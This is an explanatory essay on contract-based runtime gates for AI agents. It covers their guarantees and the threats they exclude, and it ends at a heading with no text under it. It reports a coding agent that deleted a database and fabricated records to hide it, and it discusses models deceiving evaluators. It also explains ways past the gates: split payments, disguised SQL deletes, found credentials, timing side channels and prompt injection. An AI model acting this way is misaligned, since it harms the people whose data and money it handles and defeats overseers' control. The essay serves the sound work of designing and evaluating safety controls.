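# What contract-based safety controls for AI agents do not protect against

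## How a contract-level control works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems, such as by querying a database, sending an email, issuing a refund or running a command. A contract-level control is a runtime system that checks each action the agent proposes against a contract before the action takes effect. The contract is a machine-checkable statement of which actions the agent may take, under what conditions and within what limits. Researchers published many such systems in 2026. Most are based on the reasoning that nobody can guarantee what a language model will propose, but ordinary software can compare each proposal with a fixed limit and block any that exceed it. The control protects against a harmful action only if the action passes through the check and the contract's rules describe the property that matters.

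### From proposal to effect

Suppose a customer-service agent reads a complaint and concludes that the customer should get $500 back. As Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo explain in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent's reasoning has external effects, meaning changes in outside systems, only through the tool calls it issues. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case a refund function with an order number and an amount. Without any control, the software around the model would pass this request and a credential (a secret, such as a key or token, that the service accepts as proof of authority) straight to the payment service, which would issue the refund.

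A contract-level control puts two components, a gate and an executor, between the model and outside systems. The gate reads each action the model proposes and allows it, changes it, escalates it to a human or refuses it. The executor carries out allowed actions on the outside systems, and only it needs the credential to do so. In many designs the gate also issues a capability token, a signed permission for one specific action, and the executor does not act without it. An action that can affect the outside world only through the gate and executor is called a mediated action.

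*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) specifies all of these parts for a system called the Actuarial Action Interface (AAI). AAI treats every consequential tool call as a small insurable exposure, sets aside a reserve against it, and lets the agent act only while a limited budget can cover the reserves.

### Seven classes of action and their safe defaults

AAI first sorts the action into one of seven classes, using the tool's typed specification and ignoring both the tool's name and the model's description of what it is doing. The class depends on whether the action moves money and how much, whether it binds a third party, whether it adds to stored data or overwrites it, and whether anyone could undo the change.

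| Class | What places an action in it | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Changes no stored data | View an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Only adds data | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Modify write | Overwrites data, reversibly | Update an address | Compute the change and record it without applying it |
| Destructive | Overwrites or removes data, irreversibly | Drop a database table | Log the proposed operation |
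| Low monetary | Moves money, up to a fixed cap | Issue a small coupon | The action itself |
| High monetary | Moves money above the cap | Issue a large refund | Draft for human approval |
| External commitment | Binds a third party outside the system's control | Email a customer | Escalate to a human |

Some actions fit two categories, such as a wire transfer that also notifies a vendor, which both moves money and creates an obligation to a third party. AAI classes this as an external commitment because Chen regards such obligations as harder to insure than money. The monetary cap is a published term of the contract and does not rise with the budget. Otherwise, an operator with a large budget could quietly get large refunds classed as "low".

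The safe default is the action taken when the gate does not release the original one. Chen's companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), defines it as the least externally committing action that preserves the same intent. For example, "send email" becomes "save draft", and "execute trade" becomes "paper trade". The contract fixes this mapping in advance because AAI prices each action by comparison with its safe default, and an operator who could choose the default afterwards could choose whichever one gave the lowest price.

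Three of the classes need no fallback because the contract approves them in advance and charges nothing for them. Read-only actions do draw on a separate read budget, which Chen keeps for privacy review and does not price.

### Quote, bind, commit

AAI handles a proposal in three phases. During the quote it parses the model's output into one standard form, checks the action's preconditions against the current state of the outside system, looks up the safe default and estimates the reserve. The reserve has two parts:

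c = estimated toll + margin for error

The toll is the risk of acting minus the risk of taking the safe default. Chen measures both risks with a formula that gives large losses more weight than a plain average does. For a loss L, the reference version is (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], where a larger γ gives large losses more weight. A quote does not change anything in the outside world or use any of the budget.

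When a proposal does not parse into a single admissible action, AAI uses a fixed procedure to list up to five of the nearest plausible actions and records the failure at the highest reserve among them. It never prompts the model to clarify. Counting these failures as safe refusals would make a model that produces ambiguous requests look safer than it is.

In the bind phase, AAI compares the reserve with the budget left for the relevant underwriting boundary, the unit over which the contract adds up exposure. For refunds, that unit might be one customer of one merchant over a rolling period. If the reserve fits, AAI deducts it and issues a capability token in one indivisible step, so that two agents sharing a budget cannot both spend the same remainder. If it does not fit, AAI takes the safe default or escalates. AAI deducts the reserve rather than the eventual loss, and returns nothing to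 the budget when an action turns out harmless. An agent can therefore run out of authority without causing any damage. Chen accepts this in exchange for the guarantee.

The commit phase belongs to the executor, which redeems the token only if the details in it still match. A token records at least:

- the action's identifier, its class, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its standard form
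- the underwriting boundary and the budget ledger's position when AAI made the deduction
- a hash of the safe default and the maximum reserve
- a hash of the outside data on which the quote relied
- the contract's identifier, the policy version and an expiry time

The fingerprint of the action prevents an agent from obtaining approval for one refund and using it for another. The fingerprint of the outside data guards against changes between quote and commit. If a human colleague refunds the same order in those seconds, the order record changes, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the token is void. AAI then has to quote again or fall back to the safe default. Security engineers call the hazard of a change between check and action time-of-check to time-of-use. The maximum reserve covers the related case where the same action has become riskier since the quote. *Authority-Inference Separation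 in Agentic Finance* (2026) requires a similar binding for financial agents. It ties each temporary token to the exact meaning of the action and links it to evidence collected after execution.

In Chen's design, the model never receives credentials for the database, the refund service or any other tool. A confused or manipulated model can propose any action, but it cannot issue itself a token.

### The $500 refund

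For refunds, the strengthened version of Chen's contract computes the reserve from a running total E of the money committed within the boundary:

Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50) if E is above 50, and 0 otherwise

The first $50 refunded uses no budget, and each further dollar uses 1.5 units. A $500 refund to a customer with no earlier refunds in the period therefore needs 1.5 × (500 − 50) = 675 units. This exceeds the budget of 500, so no token is issued for the refund and the executor has nothing to redeem. The largest single refund this budget could cover is about $383. Because the $500 refund is above the monetary cap, its safe default is a draft, which goes into a queue for a person to approve or reject.

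A running total also removes the advantage of splitting a payment. Each new payment uses Φ(after) − Φ(before) of the budget, so a $200 refund uses 225 and a further $300 uses 675 − 225 = 450. Together they use 675, the same as a single $500 refund. The intermediate terms cancel however many pieces there are, and Chen's companion paper proves the general result. Part of a split payment could still go out, because with a budget of 500 the $200 piece would pass and only the $300 piece would fail. For payments that AAI recognises as one bundle, the strengthened contract therefore computes the whole reserve before releasing any part. The proof holds only inside a single boundary. It does not cover an agent that spreads payments over several customer accounts or routes them through a second agent, unless the contract's author defined the boundary to include those accounts or that agent.

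### What the reserve guarantees

Any single reserve may turn out too small. AAI's guarantee concerns the whole run. Number the admitted steps from 1 to T, let Lₛ be the loss from step s beyond what its safe default would have caused, and let cₛ be the reserve for that step. Then:

Pr( L₁ + … + Lₜ ≤ c₁ + … + cₜ for every t ≤ T ) ≥ 1 − α

With probability at least 1 − α, the cumulative loss from admitted steps stays within the cumulative reserve at every point in the run.

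The derivation assumes that each reserve covers its own step's loss with probability at least 1 − αₛ, given everything that happened earlier, and that the αₛ add up to at most α. A miss is a step whose loss exceeds its reserve. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, and so at most α. If there is no miss, every loss is at or below its reserve, so the total loss is at or below the total reserve with probability at least 1 − α.

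With α = 0.05 spread evenly over 100 steps, each step has an allowance of 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, so each reserve must cover the loss in at least 1,999 cases out of 2,000. By the union bound, the chance that any loss in the run exceeds its reserve is at most 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05. This bound holds even if the shortfalls are not independent, which matters because one misread refund policy can produce a string of bad refunds. Over 1,000 steps, the allowance falls to 0.00005 per step, and the reserves must be larger to cover rarer losses.

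The gate admits a step only if the step's reserve fits within the remaining budget, so the reserves of all admitted steps cannot add up to more than the starting budget. Given the statement above, a starting budget of 500 units keeps the extra loss within 500 units with at least 95 percent probability.

Almost all the difficulty lies in the assumption that each reserve is large enough. Chen sets the margin for error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives margins from past errors. Its standard form requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Chen acknowledges in the companion paper that an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the gate's refusals generally breaks this condition. A deployed system would need a version of the method that adapts as it goes. Chen also did not test empirically whether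 the reserves are large enough, leaving that to a later implementation. The union bound is sound, but any errors in the individual reserves carry through to its result.

"Loss" here means loss relative to the safe default. For a small coupon, the safe default is the coupon itself, so the extra loss is zero by definition, even if the customer had no right to the coupon. In Chen's refund simulator, a budget that admitted only such pre-approved actions still produced a realised loss of $13. The guarantee also does not imply that agents do better work under AAI. The companion paper rejects that stronger claim, partly because an agent with no cheaper substitute for a priced action may end up refusing to act.

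### The reference monitor

The design is half a century older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers shared by people with different security clearances. A barrier around the machine could not stop an attacker who already had an account and could run programs. The report therefore proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do, and set three conditions for it.

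- The monitor must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

Anderson applied the conditions to a system then in use, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check whenever it performed input or output on a user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson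 also acknowledged that the concept assumes that the hardware works properly and that users are identified, the premises guarded and communications protected by other means.

Much like Anderson's malicious user, an AI agent has legitimate access, and nobody can vouch for what it will try. AAI's signed tokens address tampering, at least by the model, but whether the gate always runs depends on who holds the credentials. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) shows that, in a similar architecture, the log contains every effect if the component that performs effects is the only holder of the credentials for them. The paper's security bound includes a separate term for the probability that operators fail to meet this condition. Rhodes and Kang note that the size of this term is determined by credential management and other operational controls, not by cryptography.

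Keeping AAI's gate small is harder, because it contains a parser, a loss estimator, a ledger and rules for each tool, whereas Anderson's monitor looked up permissions in a table. Chen partly addresses this by making the gate deterministic, so the same proposals, starting state and contract must reproduce the same record byte for byte. An auditor can then replay a disputed decision, but the replay does not show that the decision was right. AAI also leaves several threats to other defences, including stolen credentials and a compromised executor.

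### Other things called contracts

The word covers several kinds of rule, and a guarantee about one kind does not carry over to another.

A contract can restrict the order of an agent's actions. Xiao and colleagues write contracts in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a contract can require approval before a refund and limit the refund's amount. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment (a policy service supplies valid authorisation data) with a guarantee about the agent (it refunds only within the authorised amount). Their software compiles the pair into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each tool call and blocks any call that would make a violation permanent. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets budgets for resources such as computation and uses an external monitor to halt an agent that exceeds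 them, but the monitor can measure what a model call consumed only after the call has finished.

Other contracts attach to the resources an agent might use. In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a human marks each listed file or directory "allow", "deny" or "no_egress", and the Linux kernel enforces the choice. A program may read a "no_egress" file, but it then loses network access, as does any program that receives data from that program through the channels the system tracks. A model may suggest the markings, but only the human's choice takes effect.

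Another group of contracts requires proof. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) considers an agent that must copy a file to a second site and confirm that it arrived. The service may accept the request and report itself healthy even though the file never appears, so the contract releases the agent's report only after probes that the agent cannot see have confirmed the result. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires proof earlier, allowing a call to run only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it respects the contract. *TraceGrant* (2026) combines permission, obligation, evidence and completion in one contract, which it compiles from the user's request before the agent reads anything from the network.

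An agent could stay within AAI's budget and still report a refund that never reached the customer. A completion contract would catch that report by requiring evidence that the money arrived, but this evidence does not show that the customer was owed the refund.

### Why put safety outside the model

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to behave well, the approach of most alignment research, cannot be sufficient for agents that run code and change databases. It argues that safety should come from the harness, the software that connects the model to the world. The proposed contract has a preventive side, which blocks dangerous actions, and an evidential side, which accepts a task as finished only with checkable proof, such as a test run.

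Much of their argument compares how training and written rules fail. Training optimises a learned stand-in for human preferences, and a model can exploit the difference between the two without anyone noticing. A written rule can have loopholes too, but a breach leaves a visible trace and engineers can fix the rule within hours. Rhodes and Kang add that text a language model reads, such as a retrieved document, can redirect it with no observable change in the model itself, so containment has to sit between the model's proposals and their effects.

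A practitioner's article published by O'Reilly describes a procurement agent whose contract caps invoices at $50,000. Hidden instructions lead the agent to approve one for $1.2 million, but the gate compares that amount with the cap and discards the action. It does not try to detect the deception. The article insists that the gate be conventional code, because a second language model acting as judge would be open to the same trick. Many production systems use such a judge, according to *Tether* (2026). *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's conditions and concludes that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. A judge model only partly qualifies, because it is outside the agent but still reads the text of the action it is judging.

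Ng and colleagues collected 52 public incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and judged that a working harness would have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze and fabricated records to hide it. Ng and colleagues made these judgements with hindsight, and the harness they imagined includes input filters, output filters and sandboxes as well as permission gates, so the figure of 40 does not show how many incidents a contract alone would have stopped. They present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof. Their audit of 12 agent systems is easier to check. It found that 11 captured tool output, but only two documented a gate that required evidence before accepting the work.

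They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable system would get around external limits, so alignment is what matters in the end. They reply that the same capability would let a system act deceptively during evaluations while pursuing misaligned goals. This is a fair argument against relying on training alone, but it does not show that the limits would hold. They acknowledge as a limitation that the contract constrains the agent's actions and submissions but does not change its goals.

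The form of an action limits what a contract can check. The invoice check works because the proposal arrives as a typed call with a vendor and an amount. Free text, or a judgement such as whether an email is phishing, may have no field to compare with a rule, so O'Reilly's article relies on human review and reversible actions in these cases. The problem is harder for agents that work through a command line. *Tether* notes that existing monitors assume calls whose meaning is known and whose targets appear in their arguments. A shell command may meet neither condition. Cui and colleagues point out that one accepted call can start further programs, write temporary files and make direct requests to the operating system, none of which the gate checked when it approved the call.

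## What makes a threat excluded

An excluded threat is a way of causing harm that a control's guarantee does not cover, even when the control works as designed. Suppose an approved shell command starts a program that deletes a file the control never checked. Whether the control has failed depends on what its designers promised. If they promised only to check the commands an agent proposes, the control worked as designed even though the file was deleted.

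### Guarantees with conditions attached

Engineers write conditional promises as assume-guarantee contracts, for which Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, give a general mathematical theory. Each contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about the component itself. Xiao and colleagues treat the agent as the component. If A and G are sets of possible runs, and M is the set of runs the agent can produce, the agent satisfies the contract when:

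M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

A run satisfies a contract if it keeps the guarantee (G) or falls outside the assumption (A). In the refund contract that Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) present in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, A concerns the policy service's data and G concerns the size of refunds. Suppose the true limit is $42 and an attacker makes the service report $5,000. An agent that then refunds $4,000 still satisfies the contract, because A has failed and G no longer applies. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues call a guarantee in this state vacuous.

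A failed assumption can be read in two ways. In program verification, the assumption A and the guarantee usually form a plain implication, which is true whenever A is false. In system design, whoever builds the system's surroundings is also responsible for making A true, so a deployment that violates A is defective and someone is accountable for it. The second reading is more useful for agents because it gives an operator something to fix, although it does not recover the lost $4,000.

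Research on synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification, shows how a failed assumption can free the controller from its guarantees. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) studies one class of assume-guarantee specification and describes two flaws in the standard solutions. A controller can satisfy the specification by forcing an assumption to fail, and it may abandon every guarantee once any single assumption has failed. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) reports that synthesised systems sometimes stop responding usefully after an assumption is violated.

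An AI agent could exploit the first flaw. If a control assumes that the agent has no database password, an agent that finds one in a configuration file can void the guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* therefore uses only assumptions that do not depend on the agent's intentions. It assumes isolation, meaning that the agent can affect the protected system only through requests the gate has accepted. An operator can ensure this, whatever the agent tries, by running it in a sandbox with no network route and no access to the gate's files, memory or credentials.

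A control can sometimes detect that an assumption has failed. The monitor of Xiao and colleagues gives each contract one of three values: IDLE once its assumption has permanently failed, FAIL once its guarantee has, and ACTIVE otherwise. It blocks an action in the first two cases and reports which half of the contract failed. The assumption has to be a formula over things visible at the tool-call interface, such as tool results, user input and granted permissions. "Nobody else holds the database password" can't be written as such a formula. If it becomes false, no event appears in the agent's trace, so the monitor keeps reporting ACTIVE even if someone else uses the password to empty the database.

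Many excluded threats are events that would break an assumption the control relies on. If a control assumes that only the executor holds the password, it excludes the threat that someone else obtains it. *TOE Security Environment*, a summary of how to specify a product for security certification, separates the assumptions under which the product counts as secure from the threats to the assets it protects.

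### Four causes

Chen says that stolen credentials, a compromised executor, hidden side channels and "full data-exfiltration security" are outside AAI's scope. Elsewhere in the paper he adds executor bypass and notes that AAI offers no defence if an injected instruction leads to capability tokens that the gate did not issue. These exclusions have four causes.

| Cause | AAI's exclusions | Example |
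|---|---|---|
| The effect never reaches the gate | Credential compromise, executor bypass, tokens made without the gate | Someone logs in to the database with a stolen password |
| The executor does not carry out the verdict as given | Executor compromise | The gate approves a $40 refund and the executor pays $4,000 |
| The contract does not describe this kind of harm | Data exfiltration through permitted actions | The agent copies a customer's address into a permitted message |
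| The gate cannot observe the signal | Hidden side channels | The agent encodes a secret in the timing of permitted calls |

An effect that never reaches the gate can make the gate's later decisions unreliable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of an agent that can delete messages from a mailbox while a tool is reading it. If the control's records stay the same, they no longer match the mailbox, and later checks rely on false information. If the records do change, the tool's model may not include that change, in which case a proof based on the model no longer covers what happens. The designers could widen the model to include everything any agent might do directly. But if that includes breaking the contract during every call, no call can be proved safe, and the gate has to refuse them all.

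A faulty executor causes trouble after the gate has seen the right proposal and made the right decision. AAI's tokens record exactly which action the gate approved, but they restrain only an executor that checks them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* similarly requires that the input that runs be the one whose proof the gate checked. If someone swaps the input after the check, even a flawless proof doesn't apply to the input that runs.

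The gate can check an action and still allow harm that the contract does not describe. In AAI, read-only actions draw only on a separate, unpriced read budget. An agent could therefore still read a customer file after an operator cut the reserve budget to zero, because the reserve budget measures side effects and does not count disclosure as one.

Side channels carry information outside the fields that the gate examines. An operator worried about copied addresses can add a rule about message contents, but no such rule will find a secret encoded in the order or timing of individually harmless calls. The relevant property is non-interference, which means that one process's activity cannot affect what another observes.

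Data exfiltration can take several forms. A thief can copy records with a stolen password, an agent can put them in a permitted email, and two colluding agents can pass them through timing. The word "full" in Chen's list is therefore apt. AAI may stop some leaks incidentally. For example, if the reserve for an outgoing email exceeds the budget, the email goes to a human whether or not it contains a secret.

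To estimate how many attacks get past a check on tool calls, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Across 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attack success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Of the attacks the system missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others put the attacker's text into the agent's reply, so the check had nothing to refuse. The other 18 percent used calls whose arguments were all legitimate values. The contracts took each task's legitimate targets from the benchmark's own reference data, which made the attacks easier to block.

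### Bugs and permitted harm

A loss can come from an excluded threat, a bug or an action the contract allowed, and the remedy is different in each case. A bug is a failure of the guarantee while every assumption holds. If AAI's ledger let two agents spend the same remaining budget, the guarantee would have failed, and AAI's developers would have to fix the bug.

Permitted harm occurs when the assumptions and the guarantee both hold, but the contract's terms allow the harmful action. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a contract authorising harmful actions leads to harmful runs that their system certifies as valid. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives a milder example, a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match, so the bookings can satisfy the contract even if the trip is unusable.

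Permitted harm is hard to separate from harm that the contract does not describe. A workable test is to ask what would have prevented the loss. The useless trip is permitted harm because the travel contract already describes bookings and nights, so its author could have added a clause comparing the dates. An undeserved $40 coupon is also permitted harm, since a lower monetary cap would have stopped it. A customer's address leaking through a read and a permitted message is an excluded threat, because no cap or budget in AAI would stop it. Preventing that leak needs a new kind of rule that follows data from its source to its recipient. Some cases will remain arguable, because authors can extend a contract's vocabulary a little at a time.

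The line between a bug and an exclusion is easier to abuse. A developer can turn any bug into an exclusion by adding an assumption afterwards. For example, assuming that the gate classifies every action correctly would excuse every misclassification. Chen comes close to this when he makes his stress-test results conditional on the adapter recognising what each tool call does. The adapter is the code that translates tool calls into AAI's classes, and it belongs to the gate, so it makes more sense to treat its mistakes as bugs. An assumption can justify an exclusion only if the developer stated it before the incident and it concerns something outside the control itself.

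### The stress tests

Chen's stress tests compare a plain action with a disguised version that has the same economic effect. The disguise succeeds if AAI assigns the action to a milder class, charges a smaller reserve, or releases something it would otherwise hold back. Splitting an action or reordering a group of actions also succeeds if it lowers the total reserve or releases more risk. Chen kept two failures of an earlier version of the contract in the results, next to the repaired versions.

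| Disguise | Reserve, plain form | Reserve, disguised form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 refund split into ten $50 coupons, earlier contract | 675 | 0 | All $500 released |
| The same, strengthened contract | 675 | 675 | Nothing released |
| DROP TABLE inside a raw SQL call, earlier contract | 1,000 | 230 | Command executed |
| The same, strengthened contract | 1,000 | 1,000 | Command held back |
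| Permanent deletion renamed as archiving | 1,000 | 1,000 | Action held back |
| Harmless reads to find a target for a larger write | 125 | 175 | Write refused at a budget of 150 |
| The same actions in a different order | 1,000 | 1,000 | Same release in both orders |

The coupons worked because the earlier contract treated each payment separately. Each coupon was within the monetary cap, so AAI approved it in advance at no charge. Ten coupons moved $500, which AAI would have blocked as a refund. The strengthened contract keeps a running total, so it charges 675 for the coupons, the same as for the refund.

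Without the rule that totals a bundle's budget use before any of it runs, part of the money would still have gone out. The first coupon uses no budget and each later one uses 75 units, so a budget of 500 would allow seven coupons, worth $350 in total, before AAI blocked the eighth.

DROP TABLE is the SQL command that deletes a database table. When an agent sent it through a general-purpose tool for raw SQL, the earlier contract classed the call as an ordinary external commitment and counted it as 230 units against a budget of 500, so the command ran. The strengthened contract uses a fixed table of rules to classify such a call by the action its contents would perform. It classes the command as destructive, counts it as 1,000 units and holds it back.

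Both failures were within AAI's scope. The coupons and the SQL call passed through the gate, every assumption about credentials and the executor held, and the harm was of a kind AAI prices. The earlier contract priced it wrongly, and better rules fixed the error.

The same DROP TABLE command is an excluded threat if someone sends it from a terminal with a stolen database password. AAI receives no proposal, so it assigns no class and computes no reserve. The database checks the password and deletes the table. Improving the translation rules would not help, because the command never reaches them. Chen makes the same distinction when he calls the repairs "contract clauses, not cybersecurity claims".

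The repairs are also narrow within AAI's scope. Chen acknowledges that the running total uses an in-memory ledger over a fixed test period, and that the translation rules cover only the SQL patterns in the test, not database security in general. The gate might still underrate the risk of a destructive command in some other syntax. That would be another bug by the definitions above, even though Chen has warned of it, because the command would pass through the gate, which would misread it.

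### What the live panel depended on

Chen also ran three language models (gpt-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-5.4-mini) against a real Postgres database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but that other work depended on, and the other was to clean up rows marked as stale. Each task had five conditions: no gate, or AAI with a budget of 500 or 6,500, either substituting safe defaults for refused actions or escalating the more serious ones to a human. Each combination was run with five random seeds, for a total of 3 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 150 runs, which he calls cells.

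Without the gate, the loss was 1,350 in the table task and 700 in the rows task. AAI with safe defaults and a budget of 500 prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. Chen's count includes one run in which a call to a model failed. Dropping the table required a reserve of about 6,359, so a budget of 500 could not cover it however the model phrased the request.

A budget of 6,500 was large enough to allow the action. The two GPT models executed it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two, so DeepSeek-V3.1's average loss was 540, or two-fifths of 1,350. AAI did not protect the table in these runs, and its guarantee did not cover the loss, because the operator had granted a budget large enough to allow it.

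The perfect score at the low budget depends on the models having no database credentials. Without them, every change to the database had to go through AAI, and because the reserve was larger than the budget, it follows that the table was safe. The 30 runs show that Chen's implementation followed its design on these two tasks, but they are not evidence about deployments where the agent can also reach the database another way.

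The condition matters more because the models kept trying after AAI first refused them, making on average between 1.0 and 2.4 further priced proposals, depending on the model and task. Those proposals went back to the gate because the models had no other route. If the environment had contained a working password, a model could have sent its second attempt straight to Postgres, and AAI's audit record would have shown a successful refusal and no loss. Chen did not test whether any of the three models would have done this.

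### Putting deployment failures into the bound

Chen excludes failures of the deployment outright, but Rhodes and Kang assign probabilities to some of the same failures and add those probabilities to their security bound. In their architecture, Proof of Execution (PoE), a gate signs its decisions, an executor carries them out, and a recorder seals every event into a tamper-evident log, which a validator then accepts or rejects.

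The bound covers five properties. Every effect had authorisation and stayed within its scope, refused actions had no effect, the log is an unaltered account of what happened, and a replay gives the same result. An attacker wins if the validator accepts a log although the real run broke at least one of these. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem is:

Pr(attacker wins) ≤ q₁S₁ + q₂S₂ + q₃²H + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

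The first three terms are cryptographic:

- q₁S₁ covers forged gate signatures. S₁ is the chance of forging one, and q₁ limits the number of gate decisions.
- q₂S₂ does the same for the recorder's signatures.
- q₃²H covers hash collisions, where two different records have the same digital fingerprint. The number of fingerprints appears squared because any pair might collide.

The other three depend on how people build and run the system:

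- ε_tc, for trace completeness, is the probability that a lasting change happens inside the declared boundary without a sealed entry in the log beforehand.
- ε_dep is the probability that a step used some input that nobody declared or captured, so that a replay may give a different result.
- ε_clock is the probability that the recorder's clock runs out of order. Contracts expire and operators revoke them, and the validator relies on that clock to decide whether a contract was valid at the time.

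The proof shows that any successful attack must involve at least one of these six failures. The union bound then limits the probability of a successful attack to the sum of their probabilities, as in AAI's guarantee. PoE also excludes some failures outright, so they have no term in the sum. Rhodes and Kang assume that nobody has compromised the signing keys of the gate or the recorder, and they place physical side channels beyond the declared boundary out of scope.

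A calculation with made-up numbers shows which terms matter. Suppose there are a million gate decisions, a million recorder decisions and ten million fingerprints, and that each cryptographic failure has a probability of 10⁻³⁸. Each signature term is then 10⁶ × 10⁻³⁸ = 10⁻³², and the collision term is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻³⁸ = 10⁻²⁴. Suppose also that ε_tc is 0.01, ε_dep is 0.005 and ε_clock is 0.0001. The bound is then 0.0151, or about 1.5 percent, and practically all of it comes from the deployment. Making signatures a million times harder to forge would not noticeably change the bound, but halving ε_tc would reduce it to about 1 percent.

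### What keeps the largest term small

Rhodes and Kang support trace completeness with a lemma, a short result that the main theorem uses. It has four conditions:

- Every lasting change inside the boundary requires the executor's credentials.
- Before making a change, the executor sends an event to the recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgement.
- No other credentials can make such changes.
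- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

The first and third conditions force every change through the executor. The second requires the executor to obtain an acknowledgement before making a change, and the fourth prevents anyone from faking one. If all four hold, every change is logged before it happens. A leaked credential breaks the first or third condition, and Rhodes and Kang count that case under ε_tc. A compromised executor could break the second by making the change without contacting the recorder. The lemma gives operators conditions they can inspect to judge whether the log is complete, but it does not establish that any of them holds.

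Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype by injecting two types of attack, with 10,000 trials of each. In the first, the executor wrote data without a valid gate decision. In the second, an attacker replaced, reordered or deleted entries in the log. The validator rejected every altered log and accepted every unaltered one in the control set.

Rhodes and Kang caution that these results "confirm the mechanism, not a security property". An altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one, and a write without a gate decision lacks a field that the validator requires, so the validator rejects both by design. Repeating a check that must succeed ten thousand times provides hardly more evidence than repeating it ten times. The prototype tests also did not cover credential escape, the threat most closely tied to ε_tc. The injected bypasses left entries for the validator to reject,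 but a thief who writes to the database with a stolen password may leave none.

The theorem bounds the attacker's chance of winning, and an attacker wins only if the validator accepts the log. If the executor deletes a table without permission and records the deletion faithfully, the validator rejects the log and the attacker loses, even though the table is gone. PoE's 1.5 percent in the example is the chance of a violation with a clean certificate, and the chance of harm could be much higher.

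### When an attacker chooses the failure

An error term suits accidents, such as clocks drifting or engineers forgetting to declare inputs, because they happen at rates an operator can measure and reduce. A stolen credential is different because the thief decides when to use it.

Suppose nearly all of the 0.01 for ε_tc is the chance that an attacker obtains a working credential. About one in 100 similar deployments would then have a leak. In that deployment the true value is close to 1, because the attacker can make an unrecorded change whenever he likes, and a bound of 1 on a probability rules nothing out. In the other 99 it is close to zero. The average of 0.01 could help an insurer who covers all 100, but it is of little use to the owner of the deployment with the leak, who does not know about it.

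The average is also hard to justify in advance. The theorem covers every efficient attacker, including those who try to reach tools directly, so ε_tc has to hold against the most determined of them. A leak rate from past incidents reflects how hard past attackers tried, and a more valuable target will attract more effort. Rhodes and Kang call the three quantities "deployment-reliability parameters rather than cryptographic probabilities" and do not claim that PoE is any stronger than the operational controls behind them. They report no measured values for any of the three.

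Bensalem and colleagues find such estimates difficult even without a thief. They propose three layers of checks on an agent, and their simplest bound also adds up the layers' failure probabilities, so three layers that are each 99 percent reliable are together at least 97 percent reliable. But each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, which violates the independence that standard statistical estimates require. Replacing the underlying model also means estimating every probability again. Layers that rely on the same model can also fail together.

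Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts that degrade gradually, so that a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee proportionately. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes the same aim and notes that it needs a measure of how severe a violation is. Such measures exist for quantities like time and signal strength, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable one for the meanings that language models work with.

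A probability also doesn't show how large a loss could be. AAI promises that the extra loss will stay within a budget of 500 with 95 percent probability. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone bypasses the gate, the promise still holds with a probability of at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 94 percent, by the union bound. But the budget doesn't limit the loss when the gate is bypassed, and someone with an administrator's password can delete every table in the database.

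For failures that an attacker can cause at will, a limit on the damage is therefore more informative than an estimate of how often they happen. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* allows for such limits. Isolation is sufficient for its guarantee but not necessary, because an agent may keep some direct access to a service if the contract's models cover everything anyone could do with that access and the required properties still hold. A password that can only add rows to one log table might meet that condition. An administrator's password would not, so the contract would have to assume that nobody outside the control can use it.

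For each remaining assumption, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes that the parties decide whether to prove it, assign it to a named party, reduce the risk with measures such as monitoring, or accept the risk openly. They would record who is responsible, what evidence exists and what happens if the assumption fails. For example, a payment provider might agree to cover losses if it accepts instructions from anyone except the executor. According to the paper, such an agreement does not replace evidence that the provider refuses instructions from anyone else.

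## Credential compromise

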